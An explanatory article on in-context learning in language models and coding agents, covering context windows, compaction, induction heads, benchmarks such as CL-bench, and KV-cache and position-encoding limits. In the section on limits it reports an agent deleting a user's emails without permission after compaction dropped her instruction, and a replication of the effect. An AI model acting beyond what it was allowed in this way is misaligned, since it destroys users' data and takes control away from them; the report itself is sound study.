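# The limits of in-context learning: context windows, compaction and what a session can teach a model

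## What a language model can and cannot change during a session

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a continuation of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do coding agents, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's machine. What a model gets right depends on what it learned in training and on the text it receives when it is used. Only the text changes during a session. When a user corrects a model, the correction becomes part of that text and lasts only as long as it stays there. Agents now work for hours, so their performance depends heavily on how much text a model can take, how well it uses a long text, and what happens when there is too much of it.

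### Tokens, weights and context

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software turns each token into an integer before the model runs, then turns the model's output back into text. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages (*How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*).

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Facts that a model can recite without looking anything up come from the weights, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this knowledge "parametric memory". Ordinary use does not change the weights.

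The context is all the tokens that the model receives for one call: instructions, conversation, files and the results of commands. The context window is its maximum size. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) counts only the input toward this limit, while Anthropic's *Context windows* also counts the model's response. The wider definition is more useful for planning, since the response needs room too. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

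Attention connects the tokens in a context. It is the basis of the transformer, the network design that language models now use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. For each new token, the model computes how relevant every earlier token is and mixes in information from them accordingly, so a rule on the first page can directly affect a word 100,000 tokens later. The drawback is that the number of connections grows faster than the context. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, *n* tokens have *n*² pairwise relationships (about half that, if one counts only later tokens drawing on earlier ones), so doubling the context quadruples them. Attention uses the model's weights but does not change them.

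### Where the term "in-context learning" comes from

Before 2020, people usually got a language model to do a new task well by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights by training it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, without changing those weights. They put a description of the task into its context, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, added a new case at the end and let the model continue the text. They couldn't fit more examples because GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens.

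The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits the term in-context learning to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The paper describes two loops. The outer loop is training, which gives the model a broad set of skills. The inner loop adapts those skills to the task at hand within a single forward pass, the calculation that leads from input to output. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several, using the same weights each time. Larger models benefited more from extra examples than smaller ones did. However many examples it had, GPT-3 still struggled on some datasets, including tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

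In-context learning is any change in a model's behaviour that comes from its context and involves no change to the weights, including changes caused by a one-line instruction or an error message. "Learning" may be too strong a word, since Brown and colleagues left open whether the model picks up a new task on the spot or only recognises one from training, but the definition applies either way. In practice, in-context learning differs from fine-tuning in how long the effect lasts. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour in every later call, while the effect of examples in the context ends once they are removed.

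### The loop of a coding agent

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program around the model that builds each context and runs the tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most other agents follow the same pattern:

1. The harness assembles the context. It contains standing instructions (the system prompt), definitions of the available tools, any instructions saved with the project, a note on the working directory, and the user's message.
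2. The harness sends all this to the model, which generates output.
3. The output is either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command".
4. If there is a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the call and its result to the history.
5. The harness sends the whole, now longer, history back to the model. The cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call.

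Tirmazi and colleagues trace a small task through Codex, in which a user asks for a fix to a type error in main.py. In three successive outputs, the model requests the file's contents, then a patch to line 42, then a run of the test suite. By the fourth call to the model, the context holds the user's request, the file, the patch, a long test report and the model's earlier remarks. The agent seems to remember reading the file because the file is still in the input.

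Codex relies on nothing else. Its requests are stateless, meaning that the server need not keep the earlier conversation, and each new input begins with an exact copy of the old one. In symbols, let *W* be the weights, *C*ₜ the context of call *t*, *y*ₜ the output and *r*ₜ the result of the tool. Then

*y*ₜ = *f*(*W*, *C*ₜ)

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ + *y*ₜ + *r*ₜ

where the plus sign means joining texts end to end. The context has a time index and *W* has none. If two calls have the same context, the hundredth in a session and the first in another, the model treats them alike, apart from the element of chance in how it picks tokens.

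A session is one continuous run of such work, from an empty history to its end. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex. In the median step, the model took in about 119,000 tokens of earlier history and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. The context grew at 99.6% of the steps in Claude Code and 96.6% of those in Codex. In Claude Code, the average increase was 1,719 tokens. At that pace, a 200,000-token window fills after about 116 steps and a million-token window after about 580. Because each call resends the history, the total number of tokens sent grows faster than the history itself. If every step adds 1,700 tokens, the hundredth call carries 170,000, but the hundred calls together carry about 8.6 million.

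Most sessions end well before the context window is full. The harness had to shorten the history at least once in 9.7% of the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded. These were the researchers' own working sessions, and other developers may well run longer or shorter ones.

### Three lessons from one session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a project's failing tests to pass. Another program generates some of the project's code files and will overwrite them at the next build, so the developer's first message tells the agent never to edit the generated files. An hour later, the agent suspects the code that reads dates, so it changes that code, gets the same failure and undoes the change. Later, after running one unreliable test a dozen times and reading several files, it works out that the test fails intermittently because a different test leaves a temporary file behind and the order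 of the tests varies.

For the rest of the afternoon, the agent follows the rule, leaves the date code alone and discounts a stray failure of the unreliable test. Its weights are the same as they were that morning, so what it appears to have learned about the project must be stored outside them.

The rule sits in one line of the developer's message. While the history is whole, every call includes that line. When the history approaches the limit of the window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model itself writes. This is compaction, and a summary that omits the line erases the rule. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, checked 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions against the next summary in each. The summaries had dropped 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone, but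 only 6.2% of those about what to build. The sample is small and a language model did the judging, but the gap is wide, and there is a plausible reason for it. A half-built feature is there in the files for the agent to read again. A prohibition often exists nowhere except in the conversation. (Here the developer might be lucky, since many generated files open with a comment that warns against editing them.)

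The failed fix is recorded in the session's history as an edit, a test report and a reversal. Because the agent undid the edit, the code on disk shows no sign of it. A good summary would mention the attempt. If the summary omits it, the agent can only learn that the fix fails by trying it again, which takes time and tokens but does no lasting harm. The record can also be partly lost, because some harnesses save space by clearing the results of old tool calls while keeping the calls themselves. The history then still shows the edit but not that the tests failed after it.

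The agent has to infer why the test is unreliable, and its explanation may appear only in the reasoning text that many models generate before they answer. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, but with older ones the service removes it once the user sends a new message. On an older model, the explanation could therefore disappear at the developer's next message, long before the window was full, unless the agent had also included it in a visible message. The agent could still work it out again from the evidence in the project's files. If the agent fixes the test, the fix is saved on disk and the explanation matters much less.

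So the rule is the hardest of these lessons to recover, while the explanation that took a dozen test runs can be found again with another dozen. But the rule is easy to preserve, because it takes only five words to write down. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost, and recommends putting lasting rules into CLAUDE.md, a memory file in the project that the harness loads at the start of every session. A rule in the CLAUDE.md file at the top of the project survives compaction. But according to Anthropic's guide to the context window in Claude Code, a rule that applies only to certain folders enters the history when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction summarises it away with the rest.

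The next session begins with an empty history, so the model no longer receives any of the three lessons. Claude Code saves a transcript that the developer can use to reopen the old session, and it can also write its own notes for later sessions. Both methods put text back into a context without changing the weights.

### The limits that follow

Researchers disagree about how serious a drawback fixed weights are, since a context window of a million tokens can hold many lessons. Three limits apply whichever side is right. The most obvious is the length of the window. If an input is too long for a Claude model, the service returns an error without running the model.

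A lesson can also have too little effect while it is still in the window. Anthropic reports that every model recalls information from its context less accurately as the context gets longer, though the degree varies. This decline is called context rot. The effective context window, the length up to which a model still uses its context well enough for the task, is therefore often shorter than the advertised one. At step 400, the agent might edit a generated file even though the developer's full rule against doing so is still in its context.

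The last limit is that a model can lose what it was told when the window fills or the session ends. The harness may keep the complete record on disk, but Tirmazi and colleagues point out that later calls receive only the compacted version, and the next compaction starts from that version too. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, ran into this problem in February 2026. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion but take no action until told to. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. By Yue's account, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the compaction lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

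The incident may have had other causes, and Yue was not sure of having removed every setting that told the agent to be proactive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore staged the situation 100 times with a smaller, openly available model in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). Before compaction, the agent never deleted anything without permission. After compaction, it did in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction.

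## How models learn from what is in their context

A model's weights stay fixed during a session, so the ability to learn something new from text must already be in them when training ends. Researchers have described this ability as a copying circuit, as a statistical fit to the examples in the prompt, and as recognition of a task from training. These descriptions partly overlap, and most of the evidence for them comes from models far simpler than those that now run coding agents.

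### Induction heads

A transformer processes its input in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side, each with its own relevance scores. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind of head that continues repeated sequences. Take an input of five made-up words, each of them one token:

lum dek rin sol lum

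The best guess for the next word is "dek", because "dek" followed "lum" the last time. Two heads in different layers work together to produce it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "dek" now carries a trace of "lum".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "lum", with these traces. The strongest match is at "dek".
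3. The induction head copies "dek" from that position into its output, which raises the probability of "dek" as the next token.

The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so the circuit needs at least two layers, and Olsson and colleagues did not find it in models with only one. In deeper models it appeared within a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text. The team measured this ability by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token of a text with the error at the 50th. In small models, disabling the heads weakened the ability. In large models, the evidence that the heads were responsible was mostly that they appeared at the same time as the improvement.

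Copying explains much of what an agent does, such as reusing a file path from an earlier command or keeping to the variable names in a file. It can't explain a correct answer that appears nowhere in the context. Some heads match more loosely, for instance by pairing a phrase with its translation, but this is a broader sense of copying than in the five-word example.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of a whole task, such as "give the opposite of this word". When they disabled each kind in turn in 12 language models, losing the function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step toward developing a more general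 mechanism.

### In-context learning as a gradient step

Training adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that an attention layer can make the same prediction as a model trained for one such step on the examples in the layer's context, without changing its own weights.

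Their main case is linear regression. The context holds *N* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and a new input *x*_q, and the model has to predict the matching *y*. Imagine a small linear model with weights *w* that predicts *w*·*x*. Its error on the examples is

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

If *w* starts at zero, one gradient step of size η gives

*w*₁ = (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

and the prediction for the new input is

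*ŷ* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ·*x*_q)

The last line has the form of attention, except that standard transformers also rescale the scores. The product *x*ᵢ·*x*_q measures how relevant example *i* is to the new case, and *y*ᵢ is what the layer takes from that example. The small model *w* exists only in the analysis. Further layers can act as further steps. Simple transformers trained on random regression problems behaved much like this construction.

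Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow the rule *y* = 3*x*, and η is 0.4. Then *w*₁ = 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3, and for *x* = 4 the layer correctly predicts 12, although 12 is not in the context. But the step size is fixed in training and suits the inputs that were common in training. If the second example is (3, 9) instead, which follows the same rule, *w*₁ is 6, twice what it should be. More layers can correct some of this error.

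The account explains how a model can work out a numerical rule that was not in its training data, and why more examples help, but it explains much less about language. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B, an open language model, with actual gradient descent on the same examples. The order of the examples affected the two differently. In the formula above, order makes no difference, because a sum is the same in any order.

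### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) treated the context as evidence about which task is under way. Training text comes from many sources with different regularities, and a model that predicts it well has to infer which regularity applies. In simplified form,

*p*(answer | context) = Σ *p*(answer | task, context) × *p*(task | context)

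where the sum runs over the tasks that the model met in training. Each new example shifts the probabilities of the tasks.

Suppose a model has to label film reviews, and the examples in its prompt reverse the usual labels, so that praise is marked "negative". The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of normal labels, and each reversed example is four times as likely if the labels really are reversed. After three examples, the odds still favour normal labels, by 99 to 64. After four, they favour reversed labels, by 256 to 99. After ten, they favour reversed labels by more than 10,000 to 1, and an eleventh example would barely change the probability. This is a natural explanation for why one example brought much of the gain in GPT-3's quiz results.

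It also fits a surprising result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). On classification and multiple-choice tasks, replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered accuracy only slightly. The examples still showed the topic, the possible labels and the format, which was apparently enough for the models to recognise the task.

This account has more trouble explaining how models learn new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023, *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*) trained small transformers on regression problems and varied how many different problems the training data contained. With few problems, the models behaved like Bayesian inference that assumes no other problems exist, and they did badly on new ones. Above a certain number, they solved unfamiliar problems almost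 as well as the best possible method. One can still call that Bayesian inference with broader assumptions, but then the account rules out very little. What a model can learn from its context seems to depend on how varied its training was.

### How the ability can fade during training

Training can also take the ability away. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images and a final unlabelled one. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the final image, so a model could find the right label in the sequence. But every class kept its label throughout training, so a model could instead store the labels in its weights.

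The team tested which method a model was using by giving it sequences with randomly reassigned labels, so that stored labels were useless and guessing would score 50%. Accuracy first rose and then fell during training, even as the training error kept falling, because the models were slowly switching to stored labels. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps, too early to see the decline, while most of these runs lasted 50 million. Deeper models showed the same decline. The decline was slower when there were more classes to memorise, or when a few classes were common and most were rare, as with words in ordinary language. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, appeared to prevent it.

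These models were tiny and trained on a repetitive task. Large language models still learn from context after far longer training, perhaps because so much of what they read is rare or new. But Singh and colleagues also found early signs that the circuits for the two methods compete, which matters whenever the context contradicts something the model already knows.

### What more examples add

GPT-3's context window could hold at most about a hundred examples. By 2024, windows of a million tokens could hold thousands, and *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of using that many with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Increasing the number of examples from a handful to hundreds or thousands improved results on a wide range of tasks, including translation into languages with little training text. When sentiment labels were reversed, accuracy was poor at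 first and recovered as the number of examples grew, much as we would expect from the odds in the film-review case. On some tasks, though, performance peaked and then fell slightly as the team added more examples.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, examined why extra examples help. On classification tasks, several with dozens of possible labels, they found that performance kept improving up to hundreds or thousands of examples. The order of the examples mattered less as their number grew, although sorting them by label hurt performance. Most of the benefit remained when the team restricted attention so that each example could attend only to a small group of neighbours, while the new case could still attend to all the examples. It seems the models were largely finding similar examples and reusing their labels, which is closer to an induction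 head than to fitting a rule to the whole set. On that reading, gains flatten once the context contains a close match for most new cases.

Newer studies replace ready-made examples with practice. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) let agents work for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and tracked their average score. The scores closely followed a curve that levels off:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

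*S*max is the ceiling, *t*mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted ceiling is 55 points out of 100, *t*mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. The fitted curve reaches about 30 points after one hour, 48 after six and 51 after twelve, so the second six hours add about three points. GLM 5.1, an open model, has the highest ceiling of the five models at 63, but its curve reaches only about 38 after twelve hours, so that ceiling is an extrapolation. Extra hours also allow more attempts and more computation, so not all of the gain comes from learning.

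Some models may be getting past this plateau. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

### De Wynter's test of whether this is learning

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from its examples or only recognises it. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2026) argues mathematically that this process counts as learning, even though the model never explicitly stores what it observes and relies on its prior knowledge and the examples it is given. Experiments are then needed to determine how well it learns.

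De Wynter's large-scale experiments tried to remove or control for other reasons a model might score well. The model might have memorised the answers or encountered the task in its pretraining data (the large amounts of general text used in the main phase of training). The test cases might closely resemble the examples, or the score might depend on a lucky choice of wording or prompting style.

As the number of examples grew, accuracy depended less on how they were distributed, which model was used and how the prompt was phrased. The models were picking up regularities in the prompt. This helped as long as the regularities held, but it left the models sensitive to shifts in the distribution of the data, especially with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Accuracy also varied between formally similar tasks, although a model that had learned the underlying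 rule of one should have done about as well on the other.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is effective but generalises only to a limited degree to unseen tasks. De Wynter attributes this limit to autoregression, in which a model generates text one token at a time from the tokens so far, and argues that this produces an improvised encoding too fragile for general use. The uneven scores support the conclusion reasonably well but are weaker evidence about the cause, since better training might even them out without changing how models generate text.

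### CL-bench: learning new knowledge from a document

A developer's context is more likely to contain a manual or a set of project rules than formal tasks or labelled examples. In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University published CL-bench, which tests whether models can take new knowledge from a document and apply it. It has 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. Domain experts invented some of the contexts, such as the legal system of a fictional country. For others, they altered real material or chose specialised and recent material that training data hardly covers. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work. When the team ran the tasks without the contexts, the share solved fell below 1%, so success on CL-bench has to come almost entirely from the context.

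For each task, the experts wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements, called rubrics. The lists averaged 16.6 requirements, and the longest had 114. A language model, GPT-5.1, checked every answer against the requirements, and its judgements agreed with those of human annotators and of two other models more than 90% of the time. A task counted as solved only if the answer met every requirement.

One context documents the software of a drone delivery service. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and demands a command that would skip the safety checks, but no such command exists. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use it and wrote an alternative. However, the alternative left out the documented command for requesting airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of four requirements and counted as a failure.

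The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The last two columns of the table give the share of failed answers in which the model ignored something in the context and the share in which it used something in the context wrongly. Many failed answers had both problems, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Model | All tasks solved (%) | Discovery and simulation tasks solved (%) | Context ignored (%) | Context misused (%) |
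|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 18.1 | 55.3 | 61.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 11.7 | 59.3 | 65.4 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 13.7 | 59.7 | 65.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6 | 12.6 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 60.3 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 10.1 | 56.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | 9.0 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 66.1 | 60.0 |

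Stronger models tended to ignore less of the context, but they misused it about as often as weaker ones. More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's solve rate from 21.2% at the low setting to 23.7% at the high one. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1.

Models did worst in the category called empirical discovery and simulation, averaging about 12%. The other categories supply rules or procedures to apply, while this one requires a model to infer a law from data or reason about a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring laws from data is a fundamental difficulty, but their more detailed results are mixed. On experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both higher than their scores on the whole benchmark. Observational data (16.8% for GPT-5.1) and simulated environments (under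 11% for most models) brought the category's average down.

How a task used knowledge mattered at least as much as its subject. Every model solved more than 29% of the legal tasks that required finding and applying explicit provisions. Scores were much lower on legal tasks that called for advice on a messy case, with a gap of over 25 points for Qwen 3 Max.

Scores fell as inputs grew, most of all for Claude Opus 4.5, which dropped over 20 points between inputs of up to 15K and those above 120K. These lengths are probably in characters, because the longest input is 65,000 tokens, and *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026), a later study of the same benchmark, reports a maximum of 247,000 characters. The average input was only 10,400 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window, so most of these failures happened with the window nearly empty.

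### How much of the difficulty is strict scoring

An all-or-nothing score can make a fairly good answer look like a complete failure, because a model can follow the main line of reasoning correctly and still miss a few scattered requirements (*ContextGuard*, 2026). Zhong, Li and colleagues measured this effect in July 2026 in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. GPT-5.1, at a medium reasoning setting, met 76.01% of the requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. If misses fell at random, an answer with a 76% chance of meeting each of 16.6 requirements would meet all of them only about 1% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because misses cluster in certain tasks.

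Most failed answers missed at least two requirements, so Zhong and colleagues go a little too far in describing most failures as near misses. Only 281 of the failed answers, roughly a fifth, missed exactly one. If the benchmark forgave one miss per task, GPT-5.1 would score about 37%, so strict grading explains part of its low score. But strict grading is often appropriate, because a delivery plan without airspace clearance is useless however good the rest of it is.

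When a model missed only one requirement, 75.3% of the time it had the facts right but broke a local rule about format, order, special cases or completeness. In one of the study's examples, a user asks the model to log anomalies in a stream of events. The context states, far from the request, that a skipped event number calls for one exact warning label. A model that spots the gap but leaves out the label fails. Of all such local requirements, 76.7% can't be inferred from the user's request and appear only in the surrounding context.

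Twelve existing methods for retrieving passages, reorganising the context or checking answers gained less than one point over giving GPT-5.1 the whole context. Zhong and colleagues instead had the model list the rules that the context imposes on the answer, write a draft with that list in view, check the draft against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. General self-criticism with the same amount of computation brought no gain, and lists taken from other tasks made results worse. When asked, the model could state 94.4% of the local rules on which the benchmark would judge it. So it could find the rules in the text, but it did not reliably apply them unless something highlighted them.

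All the models in the February table date from 2025, so their scores don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page follows newer results through the benchmark's public leaderboard. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a later companion test from the same teams, with 405 tasks that draw on everyday messages, scattered notes and activity records instead of orderly documents. For contexts that include images, *CLBench-V* reports a best overall score of 0.2847 among six recent models, though its tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

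### Several tasks in one context

About half the tasks in CL-bench come in sequence and build on earlier answers. A working session is less orderly. An agent may fix a date parser, write documentation and then return to a failing test. Everything stays in the same context, so material from one task can interfere with another.

The regression formula shows this when a context mixes two tasks. Suppose the context contains the two earlier examples of *y* = 3*x*, (1, 3) and (2, 6), and two examples of a different task, *y* = −*x*, (1, −1) and (2, −2). With four examples and the same step size of 0.4, the layer arrives at *w*₁ = 0.1 × (3 + 12 − 1 − 4) = 1. This is the average of the two slopes, 3 and −1, and is wrong for both tasks. For *x* = 4 the layer predicts 4, but the correct answer for the second task is −4.

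*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, a theoretical paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proves a general result for linear attention about when earlier material helps with a later task and when it hurts. It splits the prediction error into bias, variance and interference between tasks. Earlier examples act as extra data if the tasks are alike, but pull the prediction away from the right answer if the tasks conflict. The paper also covers attention that draws only on earlier tokens, as in language models, and suggests that mixing tasks is one reason why their order matters and why performance drops in long prompts.

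The proofs apply to linear attention, which has no sharp way to exclude irrelevant examples. Standard attention can give nearly all its weight to a few tokens, so a clear heading such as "new task" might help a model keep two rules apart. How well that works in a long session has to be tested.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, tested how well models retain a task when others follow it in the context. Each task was a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one, so learning a task meant learning a table of probabilities. Research on human memory has found that people remember better when they spread out their practice, and some language models showed the same effect. They retained a task better when its examples came in several batches with other material in between,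 and one spacing worked best. Mamba and RWKV, two designs that replace standard attention with a more efficient running memory, forgot in a more human-like pattern than the transformers but retained less. Repeating a rule at intervals may therefore work better than stating it several times at the start, although Markov chains are very different from coding rules.

Tests with realistic work suggest that interference need not cancel out the benefit of experience. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (also called CL-Bench, but unrelated to the Tencent benchmark) gives systems sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, database queries and disease forecasting. The tasks in a sequence share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase, that a system can discover only by carrying information from one task to the next. Plain in-context learning with Claude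 Sonnet 4.6 ranks first among the 12 systems on the leaderboard, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model inside Claude Code scores 0.185 and costs more to run, at an average of $38.60 against $30.43. The lead is small and all the rewards are low, but so far the more elaborate systems have not beaten simply leaving earlier work in the context.

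## What limits the length of the context window

If agents do as well with earlier work left in the context as they do with more elaborate systems, a longer context window would probably help them. Computation, memory and training all limit its length. Newer designs need far less computation and memory, yet the leading models of late 2026 have windows about as long as the one Google introduced in early 2024.

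### Computation

In full attention, each token attends to every earlier token, so a context ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Each head in each layer compares about 5 billion pairs of tokens when the context is 100,000 tokens long, and about 500 billion when it is a million.

The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the length, because each token passes through the weights once. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, shows how the two combine. To read *n* tokens, it needs roughly

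140 billion × *n* + 1.3 million × *n*²

additions and multiplications, where the first term comes from the weights and the second from attention. The terms are equal at about 107,000 tokens. Going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 therefore multiplies the total work by about 18, while going from 100,000 to a million multiplies it by about 54. (Meta trained the original version for contexts of only 8,192 tokens, so the larger figures are hypothetical.)

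An agent resends its whole history at every call, but the server can reuse much of its earlier computation. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query with the keys of that token and earlier ones to determine how much weight to give each token's value, which holds the information the token passes on. Earlier tokens never attend to later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the context grows, and the server can store them in a KV cache. To process the 875 new tokens in Zhu and colleagues' median step, each head makes about 104 million comparisons with a cache, compared with about 7.2 billion without one.

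### Memory

The cache has to hold a key and a value for every token, in every layer. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each contains. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes. One token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB, so a million tokens would take up about 328 GB.

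The model's weights need only about 140 GB at the same precision, and a common data-centre GPU has 80 GB of memory. All the users of a server can share one copy of the weights, but each session needs its own cache because its history is different. A session of 119,000 tokens, the median Zhu and colleagues report, would need a 39 GB cache. A larger cache also slows generation, since with full attention the GPU has to read the whole cache to produce each new token. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), moving data in and out of memory takes up most of the time spent generating text.

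A shortage of memory can reduce the usable context well below what the model itself can handle. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats memory and the model's own window as separate limits, and the smaller one applies. The system moves older parts of the cache from the GPU to the computer's main memory and disk, then loads back the blocks that seem relevant to the current step. On a laptop with a 24 GB GPU, it gave a 27-billion-weight Qwen model access to a history of up to a million tokens while the model generated about 50 tokens per second. But the model can still process at most 256K tokens at any one step, because that limit comes from its training and extra storage doesn't raise it.

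### Position encodings and long training sequences

"Edit main.py but not dates.py" and "edit dates.py but not main.py" contain the same words. Attention scores that depended only on the words would have trouble telling them apart, so models also need information about position. Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split each query and key into pairs of numbers. Each pair is the position of an arrow on a flat surface, and the method turns the arrow by an angle that depends on the token's place in the context. At position *m*, arrow *i* turns by

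*m* × θᵢ, where θᵢ = 10,000^(−2*i*/*d*)

and *d* is the head dimension. When a head compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, only the difference (*m* − *n*)θᵢ matters, so the score reflects how far apart the tokens are.

The arrows turn at very different speeds. With a head dimension of 128, the fastest completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. The slowest arrow therefore turns only 27 degrees between the two ends of a 4,096-token text, but 217 degrees across 32,768 tokens. A model trained only on texts of 4,096 tokens has never encountered such a large angle for this arrow, and the resulting scores can be badly wrong.

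The simplest remedy that *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites is positional interpolation, which divides every position by a constant, here 8, so that position 32,768 gets the angles of position 4,096. Neighbouring tokens then differ by only an eighth of the usual angle, which blurs the order of nearby words. NTK-aware scaling avoids most of this blurring by raising the constant 10,000 in the formula. Raising it to about 83,000 slows the slowest arrow eightfold and leaves the fastest unchanged. YaRN leaves the fast arrows alone, fully rescales the slow ones and blends the two treatments for those in between.

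Rescaling gives the model angles it has seen before, but it can't teach the model to find the right passage among eight times as many tokens. Developers therefore also train on long sequences, usually late in training because long sequences take more compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that training for that family of open models started with sequences of 4K tokens and moved to 16K, 64K and finally a million.

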